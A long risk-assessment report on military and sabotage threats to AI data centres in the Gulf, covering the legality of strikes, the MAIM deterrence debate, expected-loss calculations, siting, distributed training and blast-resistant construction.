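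Several of the grounds Iran has relied on fail these tests. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target, because each building must qualify on its own, whoever owns it. A list of 18 companies therefore has no legal force. An attacker also cannot bomb a site to find out what it does. The prevailing view is that the attacker must treat an object as civilian when in doubt. According to Just Security's July article, an advantage that is only political, economic or psychological does not count. If Soliman is right that Iran's aim was to scare off investors, that aim could not justify the strikes.

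A building with mixed customers is a harder case. Suppose it hosts three banks and an air force's system for planning strikes. The planning system passes the first test, and if destroying it would hinder the air force now, it also passes the second. On the majority view, the whole building is then a military objective, however small the air force's share of the servers. A separate hall next door that serves only civilians keeps its protection, so a military tenant in one hall of a large campus does not expose the other civilian halls to attack, at least in law.

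The attacker must then meet two more requirements, proportionality and precautions. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm, for instance by choosing another weapon.

Lawyers disagree about which civilian harm an attacker must weigh against the military gain. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as entirely military, so the attacker need not count damage to the banks' servers but must still count harm to people inside and nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that damage to the civilian parts of the building also counts. On that view, the attacker might also have to use a cyberattack against the air force's system if it would work as well as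 a bomb.

Neither view gives much weight to the harm that bank customers would notice. Inconvenience does not count, so losing access to an account for a day matters only if it leads to something like hunger or a missed medical treatment. Lawyers have not agreed on whether data is an "object", so it is unsettled whether lost data counts.

UNIDIR holds that an assessment of military advantage must ignore backup copies of a site's data. Just Security agrees that a backup elsewhere does not stop a site from being a military objective, but would count it when weighing proportionality, since an attacker gains little by destroying one of several copies. By that reasoning, an air force that spreads its data over many sites makes an attack on any one of them harder to justify.

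Analysts applying these rules disagree about whether the AWS strikes were lawful. Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They add that even proven military use of the sites might not have made the attacks lawful, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that too little is public to settle the matter. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that there is a serious legal case against any data centre that sustains military operations, but that the public record does not show that these did. Moffet and Travers have the stronger argument on the facts. The strikes should be judged on the information Iran had when it attacked, and if RUSI is right that Iran did not know of any military use, the presumption of civilian status should have protected the sites.

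The United States has weakened its own position by interpreting the first test to include objects that help an enemy sustain a war, such as oil that earns export revenue. Most states reject this reading because nearly any profitable business would qualify. Under it, if Iran were at war with a Gulf state, it could argue that an AI campus earning money for that state is a lawful target.

The defending side must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, and Moffet and Travers conclude that states should physically separate military from civilian data centres. South Korea runs a dedicated centre for defence data, while Israel argues that it needs the large cloud companies because state-owned data centres cannot match them. Even if a state did separate military from civilian computing, an enemy would have trouble telling from outside, because cloud providers do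 not publish customer lists and work moves easily between sites.

CSIS expects neither Iran nor Russia to care much about the laws of war, so an assessor shouldn't rely on them to prevent a drone attack. But an operator that can show a site takes no military work will have a stronger case when it asks other governments to condemn an attack. Its staff will also have a stronger claim to legal protection, which they lose if they take a direct part in hostilities.

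### Sabotage between AI rivals

So far the attackers have been at war with the state that owned or hosted the data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a different reason for an attack, arguing that a state might disable a rival's AI project to avoid being dominated by that rival. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

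Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states could attack data centres to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it first might gain a decisive advantage over every other state, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, and they could intervene because AI projects depend on large, visible and fragile data centres. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres or their power supply. Since each state knows this, none should dare to make an all-out bid for dominance. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. They want states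 to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

Clancy and Naugle (2026) reach a similar view by a different method in *AI Sovereignty*. They diagram what a state needs for AI, including chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and mark each as something the state can build up and a rival can degrade, for instance by stirring up local opposition to a power line. The diagram has no numbers yet, so it is useful as a checklist of what to protect but not for judging how likely an attack is.

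Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may be unable to see how far a rival's AI has advanced. A breakthrough in algorithms doesn't show up in satellite images, so states could miss a real bid for dominance or attack over an imaginary one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line a state must not cross is too vague, and that a rival might see it crossed too late to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines.

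The reply is fair but incomplete, because nuclear deterrence had an advantage that MAIM lacks. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on an intelligence estimate, and might start a war with a nuclear power.

The Gulf strikes support one step of the argument, that cheap weapons can disable expensive data centres. They aren't evidence for the rest, since Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The danger of an attack with that aim also seems lower for a Gulf campus than for the main American ones. Most of the leading companies' computing power is elsewhere, so a rival that destroyed Stargate UAE would run much of the risk of war with the United States without ending the American effort. The exception would be a rival that wanted to send a warning and chose a Gulf campus because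 it is outside the United States.

### What to watch

The most useful warning sign for a Gulf site is the state of relations between Washington and Tehran: whether talks continue, how strictly the US Navy enforces its blockade, and whether either side is preparing a large attack. Threats against data centres came too late to help in March. Tasnim published its list ten days after the first AWS strikes. The only public warning that customers in the UAE could have acted on was the start of the war, the day before those strikes.

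The conditions attached to a threat deserve more attention than how strongly it is worded. The April video named a trigger that anyone could watch for, an American attack on power plants. Rezaei's condition, that the United States restart the war, is harder to use because the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes a week later. According to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*, no related attack had followed when the interview came out.

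Another warning sign is an attack on similar facilities in the potential attacker's own country. Tasnim's list appeared on the day of the strike on Bank Sepah's data centre, and in July Iran answered attacks on its infrastructure with attacks on Kuwait's. These cases are few, but an American or Israeli strike on an Iranian data centre should prompt operators in the Gulf to check their backups that day.

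Other signs concern the site itself. An attacker has more reason to strike, or more information to use, when the site gains a military customer, its American partner is publicised, or threats move from the general list of companies to a satellite image of the campus. For cables, the signs are ships that loiter over a route, drag an anchor or switch off their tracking signal. Hackers may give no outward sign for months, as at Kyivstar, so only a search of the operator's own networks is likely to find them.

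The assessor should decide beforehand what each sign will trigger, such as copying data abroad or delaying a shipment of chips.

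## Estimating the chance and cost of an attack

Precautions such as delaying a chip shipment or keeping copies of data abroad cost money. To decide whether they are worth the cost, an assessor needs a figure for the danger, usually the expected annual loss. This is the chance of each kind of attack in a year multiplied by the loss it would cause, summed over the kinds considered.

### The formula

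Risk analysts usually divide the problem into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, found that most of the literature defines risk this way. The research institute RAND gave definitions precise enough to calculate with in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005):

- Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period.
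- Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage, if it happens.
- Consequence is the average amount of damage, if the attack does any.

Multiplying the three gives the expected damage for the period. For a data centre in an exposed region it helps to split the threat again, because a missile or drone attack by a state will usually come as part of a wider conflict:

**Expected annual loss = chance of conflict in a year × chance of a hit if conflict comes × (share of value destroyed × value of the site + lost income)**

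The second factor combines the chance that the attacker picks this site with the chance that a weapon gets through. A 20% chance of a hit could mean a 40% chance of an attack and a 50% chance that the defences fail. Anyone comparing air-defence options should estimate these two probabilities separately.

This estimate covers only wartime attacks. A full estimate adds a similar line for each other kind of attack, such as sabotage or hacking, which can also happen in peacetime.

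### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose a site is worth $10 billion, including its chips, and the chance of conflict is 10% a year. If conflict comes, the site has a 20% chance of being hit, and a hit would destroy 15% of its value. The expected damage is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.15 × $10 billion, or $30 million a year, which is 0.3% of the site's value.

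Once war has begun, the first factor is 1 and the expected damage is $300 million a year, or 3% of the value, even though the building itself has not changed.

Suppose the site earns $2 billion a year, after subtracting costs that stop during a closure, such as electricity, and a hit closes it for six months. The operator then also loses $1 billion in income, on top of the $1.5 billion in damage. This raises the expected annual loss to $50 million in peacetime and $500 million in wartime. Six months is not a pessimistic assumption, since AWS still had no recovery date for its Gulf regions six months after the first strikes.

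A landlord who owns the building but not the chips would lose much less income. In an example from the risk-modelling company Parametrix, reported by Reinsurance News, a 100 MW data centre collects $144 million a year in rent. At the Abilene campus's cost per megawatt, $10 billion buys about 310 MW, which would bring in roughly $450 million a year at that rent. Lost income is not always proportional to the length of the outage. In the Parametrix example, a 45-minute failure costs the landlord $24 million in credits to tenants, equal to two months' rent. Some contracts may excuse the landlord from paying these credits in a war.

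### Which input matters most

The table starts from the peacetime figure of $50 million and changes one input at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of conflict in a year | 10% | 2% to 30% | $10m to $150m |
| Chance of a hit if conflict comes | 20% | 5% to 50% | $12.5m to $125m |
| Share of value destroyed | 15% | 5% to 50% | $30m to $120m |
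| Length of outage | 6 months | 1 to 18 months | $33m to $90m |
| Value of the site | $10bn | $8bn to $12bn | $44m to $56m |

The ranking depends partly on the ranges, which are judgements. But the two chances would matter most whatever ranges were used, because doubling either one doubles the expected loss, while doubling the share destroyed adds 60% and doubling the length of the outage adds 40%. The chance of conflict also has the widest range, because it can rise from a few per cent to 100% overnight.

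The owner can value the site to within a few per cent but can find out very little about the chance of war. RAND likewise considers threat probably the most uncertain of its three components.

### Where the numbers come from

Past attacks give only a rough estimate of the annual chance of another. If one of the past ten years had a war that reached the Gulf's data centres, the obvious estimate is 10% a year. But a standard 95% confidence interval for one case in ten runs from about 0.3% to 45%, which in the example means an expected loss of between $1 million and $220 million a year. The count is also debatable, because there are two cases if the 2022 Houthi attack on Abu Dhabi qualifies as conflict.

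Too few cases are on record to estimate reliably the chance that a new site will be hit. Drones hit two of AWS's three UAE availability zones within a day, which would suggest a chance of two in three. Stargate UAE, which Iran threatened by name, has had no reported hit, which would suggest a chance near zero.

Expert judgement can draw on intelligence that never becomes a statistic, but experts often state their conclusions in words rather than probabilities. In *Terrorism Threats to Data Centres* (2026), Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, judges it "likely" that any terrorist attack on a British data centre would come from the extreme right or from left-wing, anarchist or single-issue extremists. It considers Islamist terrorists currently unlikely to have the intent. These judgements are useful for deciding whom to watch for, but they don't include a probability that anyone will attack.

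Analysts can get numerical estimates by asking several experts structured questions separately, a method designed to counter common biases. Studies have repeatedly found that experts predict wars and political events badly, so the estimates may still be poor.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) recommends Bayesian statistics for combining expert opinion with sparse data. The method starts with an expert's estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The assessor must decide how much weight to give the first estimate. For example, an expert might put the chance of conflict at 2% a year, and one war might then occur in ten years. If the assessor gives the expert's estimate as much weight as 50 years of observation, the new estimate is 3.3%. If the assessor gives it the weight of ten years, the new estimate is 6%,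 which nearly doubles the expected loss even though the evidence is the same.

Scenarios and engineering models are better at estimating damage than the chance of war. Engineers can model what a given warhead does to a given roof. Global Reinsurance describes a white paper in which the modelling company Synthetik found that an explosion does much more damage inside a building than outside it. An outside blast usually does local damage, while one that gets through the wall or roof can ruin equipment across much of the facility.

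The 15% in the example may therefore not match the loss from any actual hit. If four hits in five stay outside and each destroy 3% of the value, and the fifth gets in and destroys 63%, the average is 15%. An owner who prepares for a 15% loss will prepare too much for the first four and too little for the fifth. We also have little experience to check such models against because, as Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) points out, only a few of the largest new data centres are fully operational.

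Forecasting groups and prediction markets estimate the probability of events such as a renewed war. Anyone can check their accuracy over hundreds of questions. But a good record on elections and ceasefires is weak evidence that they can estimate the chance of a drone hitting a particular campus, and there will never be enough hits on that campus to check. Insurance prices also include an estimate of the risk, mixed with the insurer's costs and profit. Figures from the broker Aon, reported in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), work out at 0.25% of the insured sum before the war and 5% in April.

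None of these sources solves the problem of validating predictions. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events which have never happened. In 2010 the National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis and found its framework of threat, vulnerability and consequence appropriate for organising information. But it judged none of the department's methods yet adequate for making decisions, except those for natural disasters, because nobody had tested whether they worked.

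RAND looked for an estimate that avoids the worst errors across many possible futures, rather than the single best estimate. For a data centre, this favours precautions that are worth buying whether the expected loss from attack is $10 million or $150 million a year. If a precaution is worth its price only when the expected loss is above $100 million, buying it depends on a guess about war, and the owner should know that before paying.

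### Attackers who react

Human attackers, unlike earthquakes, may choose the weakest building, so threat, vulnerability and consequence depend on one another. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that methods that simply multiply the three can misdirect spending on defence.

The formula is correct as long as each factor is estimated on the assumption that everything before it has happened. In practice, different specialists often estimate the factors separately. Suppose that two kinds of war are possible:

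| | Chance in a year | Chance of a hit | Share destroyed by a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Full-scale war | 2% | 80% | 40% |

A specialist in conflict reports a 10% annual chance of war. A specialist in air defence reports a 20% chance of a hit if there is war, and an engineer reports that a hit would cause 12% damage, each averaging over limited and full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of $24 million a year for a $10 billion site. Calculating each kind of war separately gives $2 million for limited war and $64 million for full-scale war, or $66 million in total. The first estimate is almost two-thirds too low because hits are both more likely and more destructive in a full-scale war.

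Defences also change the threat. If hardening one campus diverts the attacker to a neighbouring site or to the power supply, the estimated risk will fall more for that campus than for the region. The National Research Council warns that analysts who ignore how attackers adapt overstate the value of defences. Analysts can also understate that value, because a visible defence may persuade an attacker not to try.

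Some researchers want to replace fixed probabilities with game-theoretic models, in which the attacker and the defender each choose the best reply to the other. The council encouraged this but noted that the models could not yet handle problems of realistic complexity. Until they can, an assessor can do a rough version by hand by making an estimate, considering what the attacker would do after seeing the new defences, and recalculating.

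### Losses to other countries

So far the only losses counted are the owner's. *Globally Critical Infrastructure* (Kallenborn and Willis, 2025), an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, looks at the losses that fall on everyone else. Zachary Kallenborn researches drone warfare at King's College London, and Henry Willis was the lead author of RAND's 2005 study.

In their conceptual study, Kallenborn and Willis collected no new data and calculated no probabilities. They searched for earlier work on infrastructure critical to the whole world and found almost none. Google Scholar returned ten results for the term, and only one seemed to use it in their sense. They defined such infrastructure as systems whose loss would debilitate many countries across several regions.

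An asset can qualify as critical because it works as a global system, provides a service that is hard to replace, or is a chokepoint. Assessors judge how critical it is by how severe, widespread and long-lasting the effects of losing it would be. These effects include deaths, economic losses, failures of government, damage to ecosystems and harm to people's wider well-being. The study lists 13 examples, including the undersea cable network, the Suez Canal and Taiwan's semiconductor manufacturers.

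Its main finding is that countries that depend on such infrastructure often have no legal power to make the host country protect it, and may know little about the threats it faces. In 2019 a drone attack on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais cut world oil production by about 5%. The largest buyers of Saudi oil included China, India and Japan, which had little reason to worry about Iranian drones at home. Shared dependence may deter some attackers, since they would hurt themselves too, but it attracts those who want to do as much harm as possible.

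The study mentions data centres only in passing, as parts of the internet, and does not include them among the 13 examples, although Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes it as covering them. Today's Gulf sites would probably fail the study's test, because the strikes on AWS mainly hurt customers in the Gulf and the region has a small share of the world's AI compute. A finished 5 GW campus that served several continents would be more likely to pass.

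Kallenborn told Kahn that, judging by his conversations with senior officials, "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way". This is only his impression, but it is consistent with the literature search, which found nothing. The study recommends that governments include foreign infrastructure they depend on in their national risk registers and examine cases in which one hazard damages several systems at once. A government whose hospitals or banks rely on a Gulf data centre could do this without waiting for agreement on what counts as globally critical.

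### Why the average misleads

The $50 million annual loss in the example is an average over 98 years with no loss and two years with a loss of $2.5 billion each. If the owner borrowed $8 billion of the $10 billion, one hit would cost more than the $2 billion of its own money, and it could go bankrupt before its losses averaged out to $50 million a year. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one hit in ten years is about 18%.

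A large sovereign fund could absorb a loss that could bankrupt another owner, so two owners with identical sites and estimates can sensibly make different decisions. The owner who could go bankrupt has good reason to pay more than $50 million a year to eliminate the risk. RAND acknowledges that averages often misrepresent rare, extreme events, but used them anyway, partly because estimates of the extremes depend so heavily on assumptions. An owner should at least work out the largest loss the business could survive and then estimate the chance of exceeding it.

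Buying more sites helps only if one event is unlikely to hit several of them. If ten sites worth $1 billion each, with a 2% chance each of being hit in a year, are in unrelated places, the chance of losing three or more in the same year is about 0.09%. If all ten are in one region, with a 10% chance of a war that year and a 20% chance of a hit on each site during it, the chance is about 3.2%, or 37 times higher. The expected loss is the same in both cases.

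Even 3.2% is probably too low, because it treats the hits as independent once war has begun. An attacker that decides to target data centres will try to hit several. Spreading sites across countries may not help much, since drones damaged AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain within a day of each other.

Investors and insurers can concentrate their risk in one place without noticing. Swiss Re warns that owners sometimes insure a campus's building, equipment and power plant in separate programmes, so one event can lead to claims on all of them. Benyon, writing for the insurance trade, adds that the same data centre may appear in an insurer's property, cyber, credit and political-risk portfolios. Investors and insurers can detect this overlap by listing every asset by location and adding up their exposure to those a single war could damage.

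### How an assessment goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to use a peacetime frequency in wartime, which makes the estimate in the example ten times too low. A ceasefire does not justify returning to the peacetime figure straight away. Fighting broke out again in June and July despite the April ceasefire, and Iran and the United States were still exchanging strikes in December, so the first factor for a Gulf site is much closer to 100% than to 10%.

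The opposite mistake is to assume that the war will last as long as the building. At $500 million a year, the expected loss over 20 years would equal the value of the site. It is better to estimate the chance of conflict separately for each year. If that chance is 100% this year, 50% next year and 10% in each of the following eight years, the expected loss over the ten years is $1.15 billion. Using the peacetime rate for all ten years would give $500 million, and using the wartime rate would give $5 billion.

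Another mistake is to count only the building. According to Swiss Re, a large AI data centre can cost more than $20 billion to build, and installing the chips and other technology can double that. If chips make up half of the $10 billion in the example, leaving out both the chips and the lost income lowers the estimate from $50 million a year to $15 million.

Assessors also tend to consider only attacks on the site itself. Suppose that, if war comes, there is a 15% chance that an attack on an off-site power station or cables closes the site for six months. That adds $15 million a year to the peacetime estimate, and the same attack would close neighbouring sites too. A second cable route may offer less protection than it appears to. Kahn reports that in March the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea, the two main sea routes for the region's data cables, were both in active conflict zones.

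## Choosing the site and hardening the buildings

Owners can reduce these losses most before construction starts. They choose the location first, because they cannot move a campus later. They then decide how to divide capacity between sites, and finally how strongly to build.

### Location

Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks advises looking at threats to data centres "as a military planner would", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*. A military planner would probably start with the distance to the attacker.

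The safest sites for data centres are out of range of attack. In the same article, Mayank Maheshwari of Morgan Stanley suggests that developers could divert projects from the Middle East to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported in March that the UAE itself might have to look for sites abroad.

For a site within range of attack, distance from the launch point gives more warning time. Iran's mainland coast is roughly 250 km from Abu Dhabi, a distance a propeller-driven drone flying at 180 km/h covers in about 80 minutes and a ballistic missile in about four. The site may get much less warning of a drone, because ground radar can't detect targets below the horizon. The site's own radar may detect a low-flying drone only when it is about 50 km, or 17 minutes, away. Radars nearer the coast can therefore add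 more warning than moving the site inland. Staff can reach a shelter in 17 minutes, but an operator could not copy much data abroad.

A nearby military base can both protect a data centre and expose it to attack. A data centre within range of the base's air defences gets some protection at no cost to its operator. But an enemy also has a reason to fire at the base, and weapons that miss it, or debris from those the defenders shoot down, may land on the data centre. If interceptors run short, the crews will presumably protect the base's aircraft and troops first.

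The best compromise may be to build a moderate distance from a military base. The base's air defences can reach tens of kilometres against aircraft and drones, though less against ballistic missiles. Most weapons that miss the base will land much closer to it, so a site 10 or 15 km away might keep much of the air defence cover and avoid most stray weapons. The distance doesn't help if the attacker wants to hit the data centre itself.

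Soliman recommends clearing nearby terrain that could hide an incoming weapon. Flat desert needs little clearing, but it has no rock to tunnel into.

A data centre needs power and fibre routes that fail independently. Two power lines give much less protection than they seem to if they start at the same power station. The same is true of two fibre cables that share a trench or pass through the same strait. The owner has to trace each route back to its source. Both of the Gulf's main sea routes for cables ran through war zones in March, so an owner there would want at least one route over land.

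Backup power is harder to provide for larger sites. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the UAE's planned AI campus could, at full size, use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. A second power line to a site that large is useful only if the grid has that much power to spare.

### One campus or several

A single campus needs only one fence and one security team, and its chips can communicate over short cables. But Soliman warns against concentrating gigawatts of capacity in one cluster. If a gigawatt is split across five 200 MW sites, each with its own substation, losing one site stops 200 MW rather than the whole gigawatt.

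Dispersal limits the damage from one hit, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of hits, since every site can still be attacked in the same war. It helps most against an attacker that has few weapons or wants a single spectacular success.

More sites also cost more to guard and run. A square campus of 26 square kilometres has a perimeter of about 20 km. Splitting the same area into five equal squares raises the total perimeter to 46 km. Each site needs its own generators, spare parts, and round-the-clock guards and technicians. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* adds that builders have to get permits and find skilled workers in several places, and that every network link is another thing that can fail.

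Smaller sites can be easier to power. Epoch AI points out that American utilities are often reluctant to sign very large contracts, and that requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months. Gulf governments can build power supply much faster, so developers there have less need to split a project across sites to get power.

### How far AI training can be split

Running a finished model is easy to split between sites, because each site can serve its own users. Training is harder to split, because all the chips are adjusting one set of weights and have to keep synchronising their changes.

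The simplest way to train across sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and uses its share of each batch of training data to calculate how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results before starting the next batch.

Epoch AI calculated how this would work for a 10 GW training run at 23 American sites, linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre:

- Each batch takes about five seconds to process.
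- Combining the results takes about 220 milliseconds, of which the signal's journey through the fibre is only 24.
- This requires 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.
- Training takes at most 5% longer than on one campus.
- The network costs about $410 million ($290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches), which is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

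Distances within the UAE are much shorter, so delay in the fibre should not be a serious obstacle there. But the calculation was about finding enough power and didn't cover war. In the basic version of this method, every site waits for the others, so a strike on one could halt training at all of them until engineers remove the damaged site from the run.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that copes better with losses, in which groups of chips work more independently and don't wait for each other. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of the capacity in Epoch AI's example. When the researchers disabled whole groups of chips, training continued, and the groups rejoined once restored. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the system spent 88% of its time on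 useful training, compared with 27% for ordinary data parallelism. The trained models were about as accurate, scoring 64.1% on average against 64.4%.

A dispersed Gulf network would need this kind of resilience, but a trillion-parameter model is more than 80 times larger than the one in the four-region test. Public tests with larger models have used fewer sites. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Nvidia now offers software for training across distant data centres. Developers can therefore spread a large run over a few big sites with good fibre. There is less public evidence that the largest runs would continue smoothly after suddenly losing a site.

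Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, and to use dispersed clusters mainly above 10 GW. One reason is that a future training method might need more communication than long-distance links can carry. In an exposed region, the risk of attack could justify dispersal at a much smaller size.

### How blast weakens with distance

Public guidance on protecting buildings comes mostly from the US government and deals mainly with terrorist bombs. The *Reference Manual to Mitigate Potential Terrorist Attacks Against Buildings*, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) first issued in 2003, explains the physics of bomb blasts.

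An explosion turns a solid or liquid into hot, dense gas, which expands and drives a shock wave through the air. As the wave spreads over a larger volume, its pressure falls quickly. A wall in its path stops the moving air, so the pressure on the wall is higher than it would be in the open. The manual gives the pressures from 500 pounds (227 kg) of TNT in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure, which is about 15 psi.

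| Distance from the explosion | Pressure in the open | Pressure on a wall facing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 feet (15 m) | 25 psi | 80 psi |
| 10 feet (3 m) | 707 psi | 5,732 psi |

Moving a bomb five times closer to a wall makes the pressure on the wall 72 times higher. Most building materials fail or suffer major damage when the blast pressure in the open exceeds about 100 psi.

The duration of blast pressure matters as well as its peak. The manual compares the peak to a punch and the impulse, which combines pressure and duration, to a push. The pressure lasts only milliseconds, so it may have passed before a heavy structure starts to move, which is one reason thick concrete works well.

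Stand-off distance is the distance engineers keep between a building and a possible bomb. It works well even against larger bombs because, by a standard rule of blast engineering, doubling the distance keeps the peak pressure the same when the bomb contains eight times as much explosive.

The US military's rules for its own buildings also start with stand-off. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-01* (2003), part of the Unified Facilities Criteria, calls it the most cost-effective protection against explosives. With enough stand-off, builders can use mostly conventional construction at little extra cost, but where land is short they need stronger buildings. Morgan's *Practical Application of Physical Security Criteria* (2015) reproduces a FEMA graph of this trade-off. As stand-off increases, hardening costs less but land and fencing cost more, so the total cost is lowest at an intermediate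 distance. Desert land is cheap, so a Gulf owner should usually choose a long stand-off.

Stand-off does nothing against a drone, which can fly over the fence and explode on the roof. The Department of Defense's current rules, *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (2018), base site planning on parked vehicle bombs and devices that people carry in. They are also meant mainly to save lives by preventing collapse and flying debris, and a building could achieve that and still lose every server. An investor can therefore infer very little from compliance with these rules about how a data centre would fare in a drone attack.

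### Walls, roofs and outdoor equipment

"Blast-resistant" has no fixed meaning, so a buyer should ask what size of explosive charge a wall is designed to withstand, and at what distance. The buyer should also ask what has to survive, since the chips may be damaged even if the wall protects the staff.

Reinforced concrete contains steel bars that help it hold together after it cracks. A distant explosion pushes on a whole wall fairly evenly, while a close one tends to punch through a small area. Drones explode close to the building, so the main concern is a hole in the roof above the chips. A sacrificial outer roof can help by setting off a warhead before it reaches the main roof. Even a gap of a few metres between the two helps, because pressure falls steeply with distance near the explosion.

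The frame needs enough spare strength to carry the building after a column fails. According to the FEMA manual, structures that concentrate their weight on a few widely spaced columns are more vulnerable, which could be a problem for data centres with large open halls.

The table shows what each measure can reasonably be expected to do. The exact level depends on the design.

| Measure | Should withstand | Does not stop |
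|---|---|---|
| Stand-off distance and vehicle barriers | A car or truck bomb outside the barrier | Drones and missiles |
| Blast-resistant windows and doors | A more distant explosion; forced entry | A direct hit |
| Reinforced walls and roof | Fragments and near misses; a small warhead if designed for it | A heavy missile warhead |
| Earth banks or walls around equipment | Fragments and blast from the side | A hit from above |
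| Internal compartments | The spread of fire and water | The initial damage |
| Deep rock cover | Most conventional warheads | Damage to entrances, cooling and power outside |

The owner can't seal chillers in concrete, but earth banks and walls can shield them from the side if they leave enough room for air. The owner can also split the cooling equipment into several groups, spaced so that one explosion doesn't destroy more than one group.

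Splitting equipment into smaller groups makes spare capacity cheaper. If a site has two cooling plants and must survive the loss of one, each must be able to cool the whole hall, so the owner buys twice the necessary capacity. With five plants that each provide a quarter of the required cooling, the owner buys only 25% extra. The same arithmetic applies to generators and transformers. However, five plants need more land, pipes and walls than two, which offsets some of the saving.

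Dividing a building into compartments limits the damage and disruption after a hit. In the first AWS strike, firefighters cut the power to the whole building, and water added to the damage at some of the sites. Fire-resistant walls, drains and a separate power switch for each section could let firefighters isolate one section while the rest keep running. The operator would need to agree this with the fire service beforehand. Compartments also need vents or weak panels that release pressure, because burning gases can strengthen a blast in a confined space.

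There is little public information on the cost of these measures. According to *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*, an Arab News opinion article from June 2026, hardening, anti-drone systems and backup power are expected to add 15–20% to the capital cost of new Gulf data centres, though it is unclear where the figure comes from. That would add $1.5–2 billion to a $10 billion site. In the earlier example of a war that gradually becomes less likely over ten years, the expected loss was $1.15 billion, so even perfect protection would cost more than the average loss it prevented. An owner who could not survive a single hit might still buy the full package. Others might do better to start with the cheaper parts, such as earth banks and compartments.

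Operators have fewer options for existing buildings. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that adding protection to them would take significant time and effort. He considers keeping copies in other regions the cheapest way to protect data, though copies can't replace lost chips.

### Underground and mountain halls

Days after the first AWS strikes, Current Analysis' *Iranian Attacks on GCC Data Centers Put Tech Infrastructure Investment Risks* (2026) predicted that new Gulf data centres would need blast shielding or might move underground. It warned that the added costs could shrink the planned projects.

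Underground data centres already exist, though few companies build them. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs one in a Cold War shelter beneath Stockholm. Norway's Lefdal data centre occupies a former mine beside a fjord, and the Chinese company Tencent has put servers in tunnels inside a hill in Guizhou. In flat desert, builders would more likely build the hall in a trench and cover it with concrete and earth.

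The best public cost figures come from Larry Hall, who owns the American bunker company Survival Condo. He told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as an above-ground one. It takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for one above ground. Hall sells bunkers, and a shelter against nuclear weapons is stronger than one against drones, so these figures are only a rough guide. He also said that building in the Middle East can cost more, depending on the terrain.

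The extra cost of a shelter is small compared with the price of the chips inside. At Hall's prices, a shelter of 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres) costs $200 million, about $100 million more than a building above ground. If each of Nvidia's large AI racks takes up 100 square feet, including aisles and plant rooms, the shelter holds 1,000 of them. Epoch AI prices a rack at about $3 million, so the extra $100 million protects $3 billion of chips. At the damage rates from the earlier example, the expected loss on those chips would be $9 million a year in peacetime and $90 million in wartime. A shelter that prevented all of this loss would recover its extra cost in 11 years of peace or a little over one year of war.

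Delays from building the shelter could cost more than the shelter itself. The site in that example earned 20% of its value each year. At that rate, opening a year late would postpone $600 million of income from $3 billion of equipment, six times what the shelter added to the building cost.

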